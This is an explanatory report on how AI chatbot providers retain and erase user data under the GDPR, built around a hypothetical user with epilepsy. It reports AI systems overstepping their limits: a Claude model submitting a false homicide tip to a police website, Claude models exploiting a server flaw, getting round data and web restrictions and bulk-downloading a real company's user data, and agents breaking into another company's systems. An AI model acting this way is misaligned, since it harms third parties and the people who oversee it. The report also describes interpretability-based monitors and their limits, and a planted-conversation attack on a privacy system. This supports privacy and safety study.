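The table compares consumer accounts, using OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* (as of November 2026), Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* (as of July 2026) and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (March 2025). Google still gave the notice's 18-month default in July 2026, and Terms.Law (2026), an automated summary of company policies, listed the same 72-hour and three-year periods as the notice in June 2026.

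| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them | No fixed limit; the user can delete them | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 or 36 |
| Deleted chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | No period given |
| Temporary chats, or chats with history off | Up to 30 days | No period given | Up to 72 hours |
| Flagged chats | Longer if security requires it; no limit given | Up to 2 years, and classifier scores up to 7 | No separate period given |
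| Human-reviewed chats | No separate period given | No separate period given | Up to 3 years |
| User feedback | No separate period given | 5 years | No separate period given |

According to Microsoft's privacy FAQ, its consumer chatbot, Copilot, saved conversations for 18 months by default in 2025. That year, Stanford researchers led by Jennifer King compared the privacy policies of six American developers. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept chats indefinitely.

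The 30-day promise has exceptions that matter to Ines. At OpenAI, deleting a chat does not delete a file saved separately, so a letter from her neurologist could remain after she deletes the conversation about it. OpenAI also exempts chats that it has already de-identified and disconnected from the account. Google disconnects chats from the account before reviewers see them, and keeps these copies when the user deletes the originals. Disconnecting the chats protects Ines from a reviewer who might look up her account, but makes her copy harder to find if she asks Google to delete it. The copy still identifies her if the text mentions her name and her clinic.

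Anthropic keeps scores for up to seven years and the flagged text for up to two. A score contains much less personal data than a conversation, but once the text is deleted, Anthropic can no longer check whether the score was right. If Ines's message was scored as "self-harm", she could then dispute the score only with her own copy of the message.

Keeping flagged chats for a long time will affect many people whose chats were flagged by mistake. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day and one in 10,000 shows a real crisis. A filter that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest will flag 900 real cases and about 10,000 false ones each day. Over 90 per cent of the flagged conversations would be false alarms. A company could reduce the problem by keeping flagged chats for a long period only after a reviewer has confirmed the flag.

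### Business users and zero retention

Employers often control the retention period for business accounts. OpenAI keeps business chats until the user deletes them, although the owner of an Enterprise workspace can set a limit of 90 days or more. Google lets administrators choose periods such as 3 months, 18 months or 3 years, or no limit, and keeps new chats for up to 72 hours when history is off. Anthropic removes deleted business chats within 30 days but applies the same two-year and seven-year limits to flagged ones.

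Some businesses have had zero data retention arrangements, under which the provider does not store their conversations. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention for its most capable models, even for these customers. Banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses found this difficult, and CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* mentions the GDPR among their concerns.

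Anthropic responded in September 2026 with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer can store the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of recent traffic. Warnings go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Anthropic planned to release the system to customers in phases from autumn 2026 and let eligible organisations use zero retention in the meantime. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

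This arrangement keeps the logs away from the AI company, but the logs still exist. If Ines's hospital used it for a patient chatbot, she would send her erasure request to the hospital, which would have the text and the keys. The arrangement is weaker against misuse by the customer, because the customer would receive the warning. An attack spread across several companies might also be harder to piece together if each company saw only its own warnings.

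### The legal arguments for keeping and deleting

Storage limitation requires the company to decide how long each safety purpose needs identifiable data. Saying that logs may be useful one day is not enough. But the company can argue that the most common ground for erasure does not apply to a record it still needs for an active investigation.

The company will usually rely on legitimate interest. The GDPR's recitals, which explain how to read its articles, accept network and information security as a legitimate interest if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. But security is not one of the exceptions to erasure in Article 17(3). If Ines objects under Article 21, the company must show compelling reasons for keeping her particular record. It could probably do so if someone had just used her account to try to steal passwords, but not if the record was an old false alarm.

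The company's position is even weaker for health data. Legitimate interest does not satisfy Article 9, so the company needs a separate exception to keep Ines's message about medication, such as her explicit consent or a national law that allows the processing for a substantial public interest. The exception for protecting someone's life applies only if Ines cannot consent. If no exception applies, the processing is unlawful, which is itself a ground for erasure.

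Two exceptions in Article 17(3) can protect safety records from erasure. The company can keep what it needs for legal claims, for example if a banned user is threatening to sue. It can also keep data that EU or national law requires it to process. But treating every conversation as evidence for a future lawsuit would make the right to erasure meaningless.

The AI Act will create such a legal duty for some systems. Article 12 requires high-risk systems, such as those used for recruitment or emergency triage, to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations using the systems to keep the logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2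 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

Even then, an event log need not contain a whole conversation. Article 12 requires logging of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, and it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. A hospital could log that its triage system ranked a patient as urgent at 14:05 and that a nurse overruled it, and keep the medical details only in the patient's file.

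Providers of general-purpose models must instead keep technical documentation on how they built and tested the model, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most powerful models must also document adversarial testing and track and report serious incidents. None of these duties requires a provider to store every user's chats for a fixed period, so the company could not cite them to refuse Ines's request unless her conversation was part of a serious incident.

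### The order to preserve deleted ChatGPT conversations

A court can override a company's retention policy. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI in New York for using their articles, and wanted to examine ChatGPT's answers for copied text. They argued that people who used the chatbot to get round a paywall might delete their chats. On 13 May 2025 magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users asked it to delete or that privacy laws required it to delete.

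The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary use of OpenAI's API. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI told consumers that it would normally delete their chats within 30 days unless it had legal or security reasons to keep them. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI had been keeping deleted and temporary chats since mid-May, and that users were angry when they found out. One post complaining that a judge might examine deleted chats drew more than a million views.

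OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025. It still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving those of certain accounts the publishers had identified. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million consumer conversations with identifying details removed, and district judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had objected that almost none of the sampled chats concerned the publishers' work.

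For European users, the order exposed a conflict between American and EU law. Article 17(3) has an exception for legal duties, but it covers only duties under EU or member state law, so an American court order does not qualify. OpenAI had a better argument under the exception for legal claims, which is not expressly limited to claims brought in the EU. But that exception covers only data the company needs for the claim, and a conversation about epilepsy medication is unlikely to be evidence in a dispute about newspaper articles.

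Removing names from the sample reduces the risk to users but does not eliminate it. A chat in which someone describes being a physiotherapist in Ghent, having epilepsy and falling out with a former employer could identify Ines to anyone who had read the newspaper story. Earlier deletion protects users better, because a company cannot hand over conversations it no longer has, even under an order.

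### A false police tip that Anthropic found after 72 days

The strongest argument against short retention comes from incidents that nobody notices at the time. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a flaw in a server, submitted forms it should not have, or got round restrictions on data and web access. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

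Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a case in which the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders. It submitted the site's form, posing as a witness who recalled seeing someone matching the description near the street named on the page.

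Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The company had begun reviewing old transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests, and reached this lower-risk task last. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) confirms that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, and that they then found the tip in their records. Their system had marked it as spam, and nobody had read it.

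If Anthropic had deleted every test transcript after 30 days, this one would have been gone on 17 August, six weeks before the review reached it. The tip's name and contact fields were blank, so the police would probably never have learned where it came from. A 90-day limit would have kept the transcript long enough for the review, but even six months would have been too short for the January 2026 cybersecurity incident, which came to light only in August.

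This is weak evidence for keeping users' conversations, though. The transcript came from one of Anthropic's own automated tests, so deleting Ines's chats would not have affected the search. A developer can keep transcripts of such tests much longer than it keeps the public's conversations. Long retention can also make developers more tolerant of slow review. If Anthropic had known that the transcripts would expire after 30 days, it might have checked them sooner, and the police would have heard about the tip in August.

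Anthropic could also have found the tip with much less data. A log of what the model sent to outside websites, with the address, time and text, would have shown a witness statement going to a police form, but not why the model sent it. Novaknown reports that Claude had instructions never to log in, enter personal data or "submit anything destructive", and that Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content. Assessing that explanation requires the full transcript. A developer might therefore keep full test transcripts for a year and a log of outgoing actions for longer, while deleting most users' conversations after 30 days.

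### Ines's flagged message

Suppose a reviewer read Ines's message two days after the filter flagged it, saw an ordinary question about changing epilepsy tablets, and closed the case. Her AI provider keeps data for the same periods as Anthropic: 30 days for deleted chats, two years for flagged text and seven years for scores. Four months later, she asks the provider to erase everything.

The company first has to find the copies. It can find the chat through her account, and it should be able to find the flagged copy, the score and the reviewer's notes through an account code in the case file. It also has to check whether anyone copied the message into a dataset for training detectors. If it removed the account code from that dataset, it may have to search the dataset for the text of the message. It needs the original to do that, so it should finish the search before it deletes the chat.

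The chat is an easy case, since the company has no reason to keep it after Ines asks for its deletion. The case file is nearly as easy. The reviewer decided that there was no danger, so the file has served its purpose, and the two-year limit is a maximum that does not entitle the company to keep every file that long. The score should be deleted too, because a later filter might otherwise classify Ines as someone with a history of self-harm.

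The company has a more reasonable case for keeping the training example, because training on wrongly flagged messages improves the detector. If people who were wrongly flagged often had their messages erased while confirmed offenders did not, the dataset would gradually lose its innocent examples. In a dataset of 900 false alarms and 100 real cases, erasing 300 of the false alarms would raise the share of real cases from 10 to 14 per cent. A detector trained on the remaining messages may become more likely to flag people like Ines.

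But the company does not need Ines's own message to prevent this. Staff could invent a question about changing medication and label it harmless, or adjust the training so that false alarms keep their original weight. The company would find it hard to show compelling reasons for keeping one real message when a substitute would work almost as well. If it has already trained a detector on the message, unlearning poses the same difficulties as for any other model.

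The company then has to tell Ines within a month what it has deleted, what it has kept, and why. If an outside contractor did the review, the company must make sure the contractor deletes its copy too.

The answer would be different if Ines had spent three weeks trying to make the chatbot write malware. The company could show a continuing need to enforce a ban and detect a new account, though it still might not need all her conversations. OpenAI removes a phone number from its system 30 days after a user deletes their account, unless it had disabled the account for breaking its rules. Keeping the number lets a company recognise a returning user without keeping their chats, but it would need some evidence of the violation if the user disputed the ban.

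### Personal data in red-team records

A red-team record usually contains the tester's prompts, the model's replies, and notes on whether an attack worked and how serious the result was. It also contains information about the tester. For example, it might show that a named virologist spent six hours trying to get instructions for growing a pathogen, and that some of the replies distressed her. If the record leaked, a reader who didn't know she was testing the model might take her for a criminal.

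Developers rarely need the virologist's name to use her results. They do need to know whether ten successful attacks came from one very skilled tester or from ten ordinary ones, but a code for each tester is enough for that. A separate team can keep the list matching codes to names, for payment and support. The virologist can still ask for access to her data, and the company can use the list to find it. The company may want to remove details of unfixed faults from her copy, since they could help an attacker.

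Testers also type the names of other people. A tester might ask a model about dozens of real private individuals to check whether it falsely accuses them of crimes, as ChatGPT did to Arve Hjalmar Holmen. Each record would contain a name and perhaps a false accusation. Invented names work just as well for testing whether a model will write a threatening letter, and volunteers could let testers use their names in tests that need real people.

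Records can include people whom no one named in a prompt. In one incident that Anthropic investigated, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise and downloaded that company's user data in bulk. A full transcript of such an incident could include details about customers who had never used Claude. Investigators need to know what type of data the model took and how. Once the company has identified and informed the people affected, investigators no longer need each customer's email address, so they can replace the addresses with codes and keep the rest of the transcript.

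The developer should make these changes before it copies records into a training set. Red-team transcripts are useful for fine-tuning because they show the requests that a model should refuse. But fine-tuning comes late in training, when models seem to memorise text more readily, so a name from a restricted file could end up in a public product. Purpose limitation also applies, because a tester who agreed to help find faults did not necessarily agree to have her messages used as training data.

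Publication is even harder to reverse. Anthropic released the full transcript of its most serious cybersecurity incident so that other researchers could study it. Outsiders can check the company's conclusions, but if someone later finds a personal detail in the transcript, nobody can recall every copy.

### Ways to keep less

Pseudonymised logs replace the account name with a code. Investigators can still see that 40 suspicious messages came from one account, but an employee who reads them does not immediately learn who wrote them. Changing the codes every month gives more protection, but it also hides any pattern that lasts longer than a month.

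Aggregation goes further by keeping only totals, such as the number of self-harm flags each week. Totals show whether a filter has become less accurate, but they cannot be used to reconstruct an incident or retest a fault. Small totals can also identify people. If a clinic with three employees has a business account, a report of one self-harm flag in March may let a colleague guess whose it was.

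In tiered retention, the company reduces the detail as a record gets older. A schedule for user conversations might look like this:

| Age of the record | What the company keeps | What investigators can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | Full text with an account code | Link messages and replay conversations |
| 30 days to 6 months | Full text of confirmed misuse; code, date and type of flag for unresolved cases | Notice repeated flags from one account |
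| 6 months to 2 years | Full text of serious confirmed misuse | Retest faults and defend a ban |
| Over 2 years | Totals | Compare trends |

Under this schedule, Ines's message would be deleted after 30 days without any request from her, because the reviewer had already cleared it. The main drawback is that slow attacks become harder to detect. If someone sends one probing message every ten days, a 30-day window never contains more than four of them. A detector that needs the text of six messages to recognise the pattern would miss the attack however long it lasted.

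A company can also restrict who reads the records while it keeps them. Under Anthropic's 30-day policy for its most capable models, staff cannot read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them for reasons such as an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. These controls reduce the risk of employees reading chats out of curiosity, but they would not have exempted a consumer's chats from the order in the *New York Times* case, which applied regardless of how few employees could read them.

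Many controllers in the EDPB's survey of erasure had trouble with back-ups, and separate encryption keys can help. If the company encrypts each account's conversations with a different key and keeps the keys out of the back-ups, it can make every encrypted copy of Ines's conversations unreadable by destroying her key. This works only for copies that stay encrypted. If a reviewer pasted her message into a report, the company would have to find and delete that copy separately.

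## Interpretability work and outside audits that use personal data

After the company deletes Ines's message about her medication, its researchers may still have the activations the model computed from it. Interpretability researchers study activations to find out what a model is computing, which its written answers may not show.

### How researchers read activations

A model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. In a model with 80 layers, 8,192 numbers per list and two bytes per number, a conversation of 1,000 tokens produces about 1.3 gigabytes of data. Researchers therefore have good reason to save the output of only a few layers, from a sample of conversations.

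A probe is a small classifier that looks for one property in these numbers. If h is the list for one token, a linear probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w contains a weight for each number in h, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability that the property is present. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples, such as messages that do and do not mention self-harm.

Feature dictionaries do not need labels in advance. Researchers usually build them with a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation as a sum of learned directions:

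h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Each d is a direction and each a is its strength. On any given token, nearly all the strengths are zero. To work out what a direction represents, researchers read the passages where it is strongest, so they need readable text as well as the numbers. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) describe a version in *Circuits Updates* that averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

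Other tools turn activations into words. One, called the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It averages measurements over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), also in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by discarding groups of activations that give poor results.

All these tools work best on text similar to what they will process in use. A self-harm probe trained on examples written by staff might learn their careful style and miss a message full of spelling mistakes. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports a similar problem with a different tool. Questions that sorted conversations well in WildChat, a public collection of chats, sometimes produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

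Some of Anthropic's production monitors are based on tools that translate a model's activations into text. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text may miss more. Investigations of incidents also often depend on what the model was computing when it acted. However, the team does not think the translation tools are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

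Under the balancing test for legitimate interest, a company can justify brief processing by a live monitor more easily than years of storage for a tool that may never work. A live monitor can also discard the activations as soon as it has calculated a score.

### Recovering a message from its activations

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that different prompts almost always produce different activations. "Injective" means that no two inputs give the same output. The proof covers standard language models that start with random weights and go through a finite number of ordinary training steps.

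For two prompts s and s′, the proof considers the squared distance

D(w) = ‖r(s; w) − r(s′; w)‖²

where r is the final activation at the last token and w stands for the weights. The distance changes smoothly enough with the weights that it must either be zero for all of them or be zero only on a vanishingly thin set. Nikolaou and colleagues constructed weights that separate any two prompts, which rules out the first possibility. They then showed that training has zero probability of moving the weights into the thin set.

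The theorem assumes exact numbers, but computers round them, so the researchers also tested six models. They compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs per model, and found no matches. In a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the most similar activations, added every possible next token and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no matches.

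The SIPIT algorithm recovers a prompt from saved activations, one token at a time. The activation at each position depends only on that token and those before it, so the program tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the saved activation, then moves on to the second. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, recovering a 20-token prompt takes at most a million trials, although there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length.

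SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly from GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds. It also recovered 50 prompts of 10 tokens from each of two larger models compressed to 4 bits. Recovery from the larger of these two, Llama 3.1 8B, took about 55 seconds per token. At that rate, a message of 200 tokens would take about three hours.

SIPIT requires the model's weights and the activations at every position in a layer. In principle the last activation alone identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues have no efficient method for recovering the prompt from it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a study of GPT-2, likewise treats computation as the obstacle to recovering the text, since the hidden states contain the necessary information.

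Even so, someone with only the last activation could test a guess. They could run "I take medication for epilepsy" through the model and compare the result with that activation, as one might check a guessed name against a hash. The guess would have to match the exact wording and everything before it in the conversation, including the operator's instructions.

Other numbers derived from text can reveal it too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof to a model's probabilities for the next token. Nikolaou and colleagues also cite work by Morris and colleagues, who trained a model to reconstruct text approximately from the output of an encoder, which converts text into numbers. Search and retrieval systems often store such numbers, called embeddings, so deleting only the readable document may leave the erasure incomplete.

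### When stored activations are personal data

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that anyone who stores such activations is handling the user's text. This is largely right for the company that runs Ines's chatbot, because it has the model's weights, which work much like a key to the text. The company therefore cannot rely on the Hamburg Commissioner's argument that a model has no key, which concerned training data in weights rather than activations from a particular message. If the message identifies Ines, or a label connects it to her account, the activations are personal data, and deleting the text does not complete the erasure of her data.

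The conclusion does not cover everything researchers calculate. A self-harm score of 0.93 cannot be turned back into her message, though it is still personal data while it is linked to her. The proof also does not cover averages over a whole turn. Under the relative approach in *EDPS v SRB*, a laboratory that receives unlabelled activations without the model might be unable to identify anyone, but it could identify someone much more easily if the weights were public.

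The company rarely needs both forms, since it can recompute the activations while it still has the text and the same model version. Data minimisation therefore favours giving both the same deletion date. Researchers can also achieve exact unlearning in a linear probe by refitting it without Ines's rows, provided they still have the other examples. Refitting takes very little time because a linear probe on the model described above has only 8,193 adjustable values.

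### Studying conversations without reading them

Researchers who want to know how people use a chatbot may need only totals. Anthropic built Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, for this purpose and described it in *Clio* (2024). One model summarises each conversation, with instructions to omit identifying details. Software groups similar summaries and drops small groups, and a second model describes each remaining group. A third model then checks the descriptions for private information.

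*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy by adding invented medical chats to 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. With Claude models, even before any attack, the summaries still mentioned the disease for 49 per cent of the medical chats and the person's gender for 53 per cent.

The researchers then acted as an outsider who plants conversations to make the system reveal someone's illness. They assumed the outsider already knew the person's age, gender and one symptom. Guessing from those facts alone gave the right disease 22 per cent of the time. The strongest attack on the Claude version raised this to 39 per cent.

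A more cautious attack gave an answer only when it found a disease in the published descriptions. When the outsider knew five symptoms, the attack extracted the disease from 26 per cent of the medical chats, and every answer was correct. With 100,000 conversations in the system, the share fell to 2 per cent, still without an error. The main tests left out the final privacy check, but in separate tests, automated checks of this kind missed major leaks.

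Anthropic disagrees about the practical danger. In 2026 it let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR study about 250,000 conversations each, and had a laboratory at Imperial College London try to identify users from the published results. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the laboratory identified nobody in two weeks, though it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic considers an attack using planted conversations possible but impractical, because an outsider would not know the study's question or dates and most conversations would never enter the sample.

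Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not test their attack, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know the study's design. Random sampling protects Ines considerably. If a study drew 250,000 conversations from 100 million, hers would have a 0.25 per cent chance of selection. But that protection comes from the size of the service, and users would not have it if a hospital analysed every conversation with its own chatbot.

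*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a system built at Google, adds differential privacy to the same general approach. It adds noise when it groups conversations, estimates the size of each group and counts keywords. A model then writes each description from the selected keywords without seeing the conversations, so the privacy guarantee does not depend on a model removing every private detail. Kairouz worked on both Urania and the attack on Clio.

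The table shows the total ε for each setting, including the allowance for choosing the keyword list. It also shows what share of topics Urania retained from a comparable system without formal privacy guarantees.

| Setting | Total ε | Largest ratio between the probabilities | Topics kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 17 | 24 million | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 1.2 million | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 3,000 | 27% |
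| High privacy | 5 | 148 | 8% |

The settings that keep most topics therefore have a very weak formal guarantee. That guarantee is a worst-case limit, and Liu and colleagues found in a practical test that Urania leaked less than the comparison system. But the guarantee covers only one conversation, and Ines may have had dozens. The strict setting is also a poor choice for safety work, because it could easily lose topics such as an unusual form of misuse or bad advice given only to people with epilepsy.

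Google has since used Urania for *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), a study of prompts for making and editing images. Urania and Clio both start from the full text of conversations, so neither removes the need to delete the originals. But if the published totals are truly anonymous, Ines's request does not cover them.

### Sensitive data in bias tests

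An auditor checking whether a recruitment system treats people with epilepsy unfairly may need to know who has epilepsy. The AI Act now deals with this in Article 4a, which the Digital Omnibus on AI added. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) identifies the Omnibus as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, and IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* gives 27 July as the date it took effect.

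According to DLA Piper, Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process special category data to detect and correct bias, but only as far as strictly necessary. They may do so only if they can't achieve that aim effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. A company would therefore have to consider synthetic patient records before using Ines's, and explain why the synthetic ones were inadequate.

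The new article replaces Article 10(5), which applied only to providers of high-risk systems. The 2024 version of Article 10(5) also barred other parties from accessing the data and required the provider to delete them once it had corrected the bias. Such rules protect the people whose data are used but make an outside audit difficult. Instead of sharing the data, the provider could run the auditor's code itself and hand over only the error rates.

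Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the wider legal basis among the main changes. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor had supported the aim of making the Act easier to apply, but Mondaq reports that wider use of sensitive data for bias tests was one of their main concerns. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the European Parliament then proposed stricter conditions in line with their opinion. The digital rights network EDRi still argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards.

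Article 4a allows some processing that Article 9 of the GDPR would otherwise ban, but it does not let the company keep Ines's data for every bias test it wants to run. The company still needs an ordinary legal ground, and Ines keeps her rights. If she asks for erasure, the exception for legal duties could let the company keep her data only where the law requires the test and the company needs her record for it.

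### What changes when an outsider gets access

An auditor that works to the company's instructions is normally a processor and needs a contract that limits what it does with the data. An auditor that chooses the questions and keeps records for its own report is a controller, and Ines can send it requests too. In a 2018 case about notes that Jehovah's Witnesses took while going door to door, the Court of Justice held that an organisation can be a joint controller without access to the data, so avoiding the raw data does not always avoid responsibility.

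The GDPR sets further conditions for transfers abroad. To give an American laboratory a copy of Ines's conversation, the company must rely on a Commission decision that the protection there is adequate, safeguards such as standard contract terms, or one of a few narrow exceptions. The same rules apply if the laboratory only views the file remotely, but not if it receives only anonymous totals, because those are not personal data.

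In the Anthropic pilot, the conversations stayed on the company's servers. The outside researchers wrote the questions, tested them on WildChat and received only totals and descriptions that Anthropic staff had reviewed. This protected users, but Anthropic acknowledges that errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. If the model put Ines's question about tablets under "drug misuse", the researchers could not notice the mistake.

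Other outsiders have had less access, or a different kind of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating AI agents that had broken into another company's systems. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts but could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either.

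Deleting logs early can create a similar gap, though data protection law did not cause the earlier one. Suppose an auditor finds in March that the chatbot told a stranger about Ines's epilepsy, and the company disputes the finding in May. Reproducing the finding requires the exact prompt, the model version, the settings and any documents the system retrieved. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days, the auditor may have only a note that the leak happened.

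The company could save the few records behind a disputed finding in a restricted file and let the rest expire. For many faults, it could replace the names and check that the fault still occurs, but reproducing a leak about Ines requires her real name. Ines can help preserve the evidence under Article 18, which lets her ask the company to restrict its use of her data instead of deleting them if the processing was unlawful or if she needs the data for a legal claim.

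### Using audits to find and check deleted data

Activations can also help Ines check what the company has done. If she has kept a copy of her message, an auditor can run it through the same model version, with the same preceding text, and search the stored activations for a match. A match within normal rounding error would be strong evidence that the company still has her data. Finding no match would be weaker evidence that the data is gone, since researchers might have saved only averages or used a different layer.

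Checking the weights is harder. An auditor could give the model the opening of the newspaper article and use a lens or probe to see whether its intermediate layers represent epilepsy, even if the chatbot refuses to answer. This might expose a company that claimed to have retrained its model but had only taught it to refuse. Hu and colleagues found a similar trace when they recovered supposedly forgotten postcodes from a model's output probabilities.

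As in tests of a chatbot's answers, the auditor would need invented people for comparison. The auditor could run the same prompt with Ines's name and with 999 similar invented names. If the model had learned nothing about Ines and her name were otherwise typical, her name would have a one in 1,000 chance of getting the highest score for epilepsy. An auditor who checked 1,000 people this way should expect about one false alarm.

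A clear result would justify further tests, but a low score would not prove that the company had removed Ines's post. The injectivity theorem does not help here because it concerns the text a model is currently processing, not the text it was trained on. Ayonrinde and Lindsey tested their improved lens on intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, a different task from finding one private person's diagnosis.

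Like other leak tests, this one requires Ines's diagnosis. To compare the model before and after deletion, the company also has to keep the old version. Ines could give her diagnosis to an independent auditor for this test only, and the auditor could delete it and the activations once any dispute about the result was over.

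## What authorities and courts have ordered AI companies to do

If the company refuses Ines's request, she can complain to the Belgian data protection authority, but another country's authority may decide the case. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with an establishment in the EU answers mainly to a lead authority in the country of its main establishment. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for OpenAI, Meta, X and LinkedIn. A company with no EU establishment can face the authorities of every member state at once.

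### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* recounts. No single country's authority was yet in charge of supervising OpenAI, so the Italian authority, the Garante, could act alone. On 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*, the Garante announced on 11 April that it would suspend the ban, subject to conditions, and on 28 April that ChatGPT was available again.

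To restore ChatGPT in Italy, OpenAI made its privacy policy easier to find and added a form that let EU citizens refuse to have their data used for training, as IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports. It also introduced age checks. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) attributes these changes to the ban, not to any fine.

None of them changed the model OpenAI had already trained. The form could keep Ines's data out of later training but could not undo the effect of a forum post the model had already been trained on.

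A ban gives an authority this leverage only if the company wants to return. The Garante has also banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and the Cross-Border Data Forum reported in March 2026 that the ban was still in force because the company had not engaged with the GDPR's requirements. The ban limits the use of DeepSeek in Italy, but the company has no reason to change a model it trains elsewhere.

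### The fine that a Rome court annulled

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. It adopted a decision on 2 November 2024 and published it on 20 December, fining OpenAI €15 million for five alleged breaches:

- it had not reported the March 2023 data breach to the Garante;
- it had not shown that it identified a legal ground for training its models before it began;
- its privacy policy was inadequate;
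- it had no system for checking users' ages;
- it had not run an information campaign that the Garante ordered in April 2023.

The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

OpenAI appealed to the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. On 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante formally notified OpenAI of the alleged breaches, the Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment. The court held that the Garante should then have transferred the case to Ireland.

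The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date, and it had sent Ireland only the material on continuing breaches. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless another authority has already made a final decision. It added that if competence depended on the type of breach, a judge would have to examine the breach before deciding who had the power to investigate it.

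The court therefore never considered whether OpenAI had a legal ground for training on personal data. ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations. Christakis and Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), doubt that it can, because its power comes from OpenAI's Irish establishment, which did not exist when the company launched ChatGPT. If they are right, no authority can punish a breach that ended before the company had an EU establishment. They warn that DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities are investigating, could escape pending fines by opening an office in the EU and having it recognised.

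The EDPB assumes in its opinion that a lead authority can continue a case it receives, so this gap may not exist. But the court did not explain how Ireland could punish the earlier conduct, and Christakis and Monga suggest that the Court of Justice may have to settle the question. There appears to be no report of an appeal by the Garante.

A few days before the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon for targeted advertising, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. The court largely upheld the authority's findings of breach but held that the authority had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. The Rome judgment contains no such findings of breach for Ines to cite against OpenAI.

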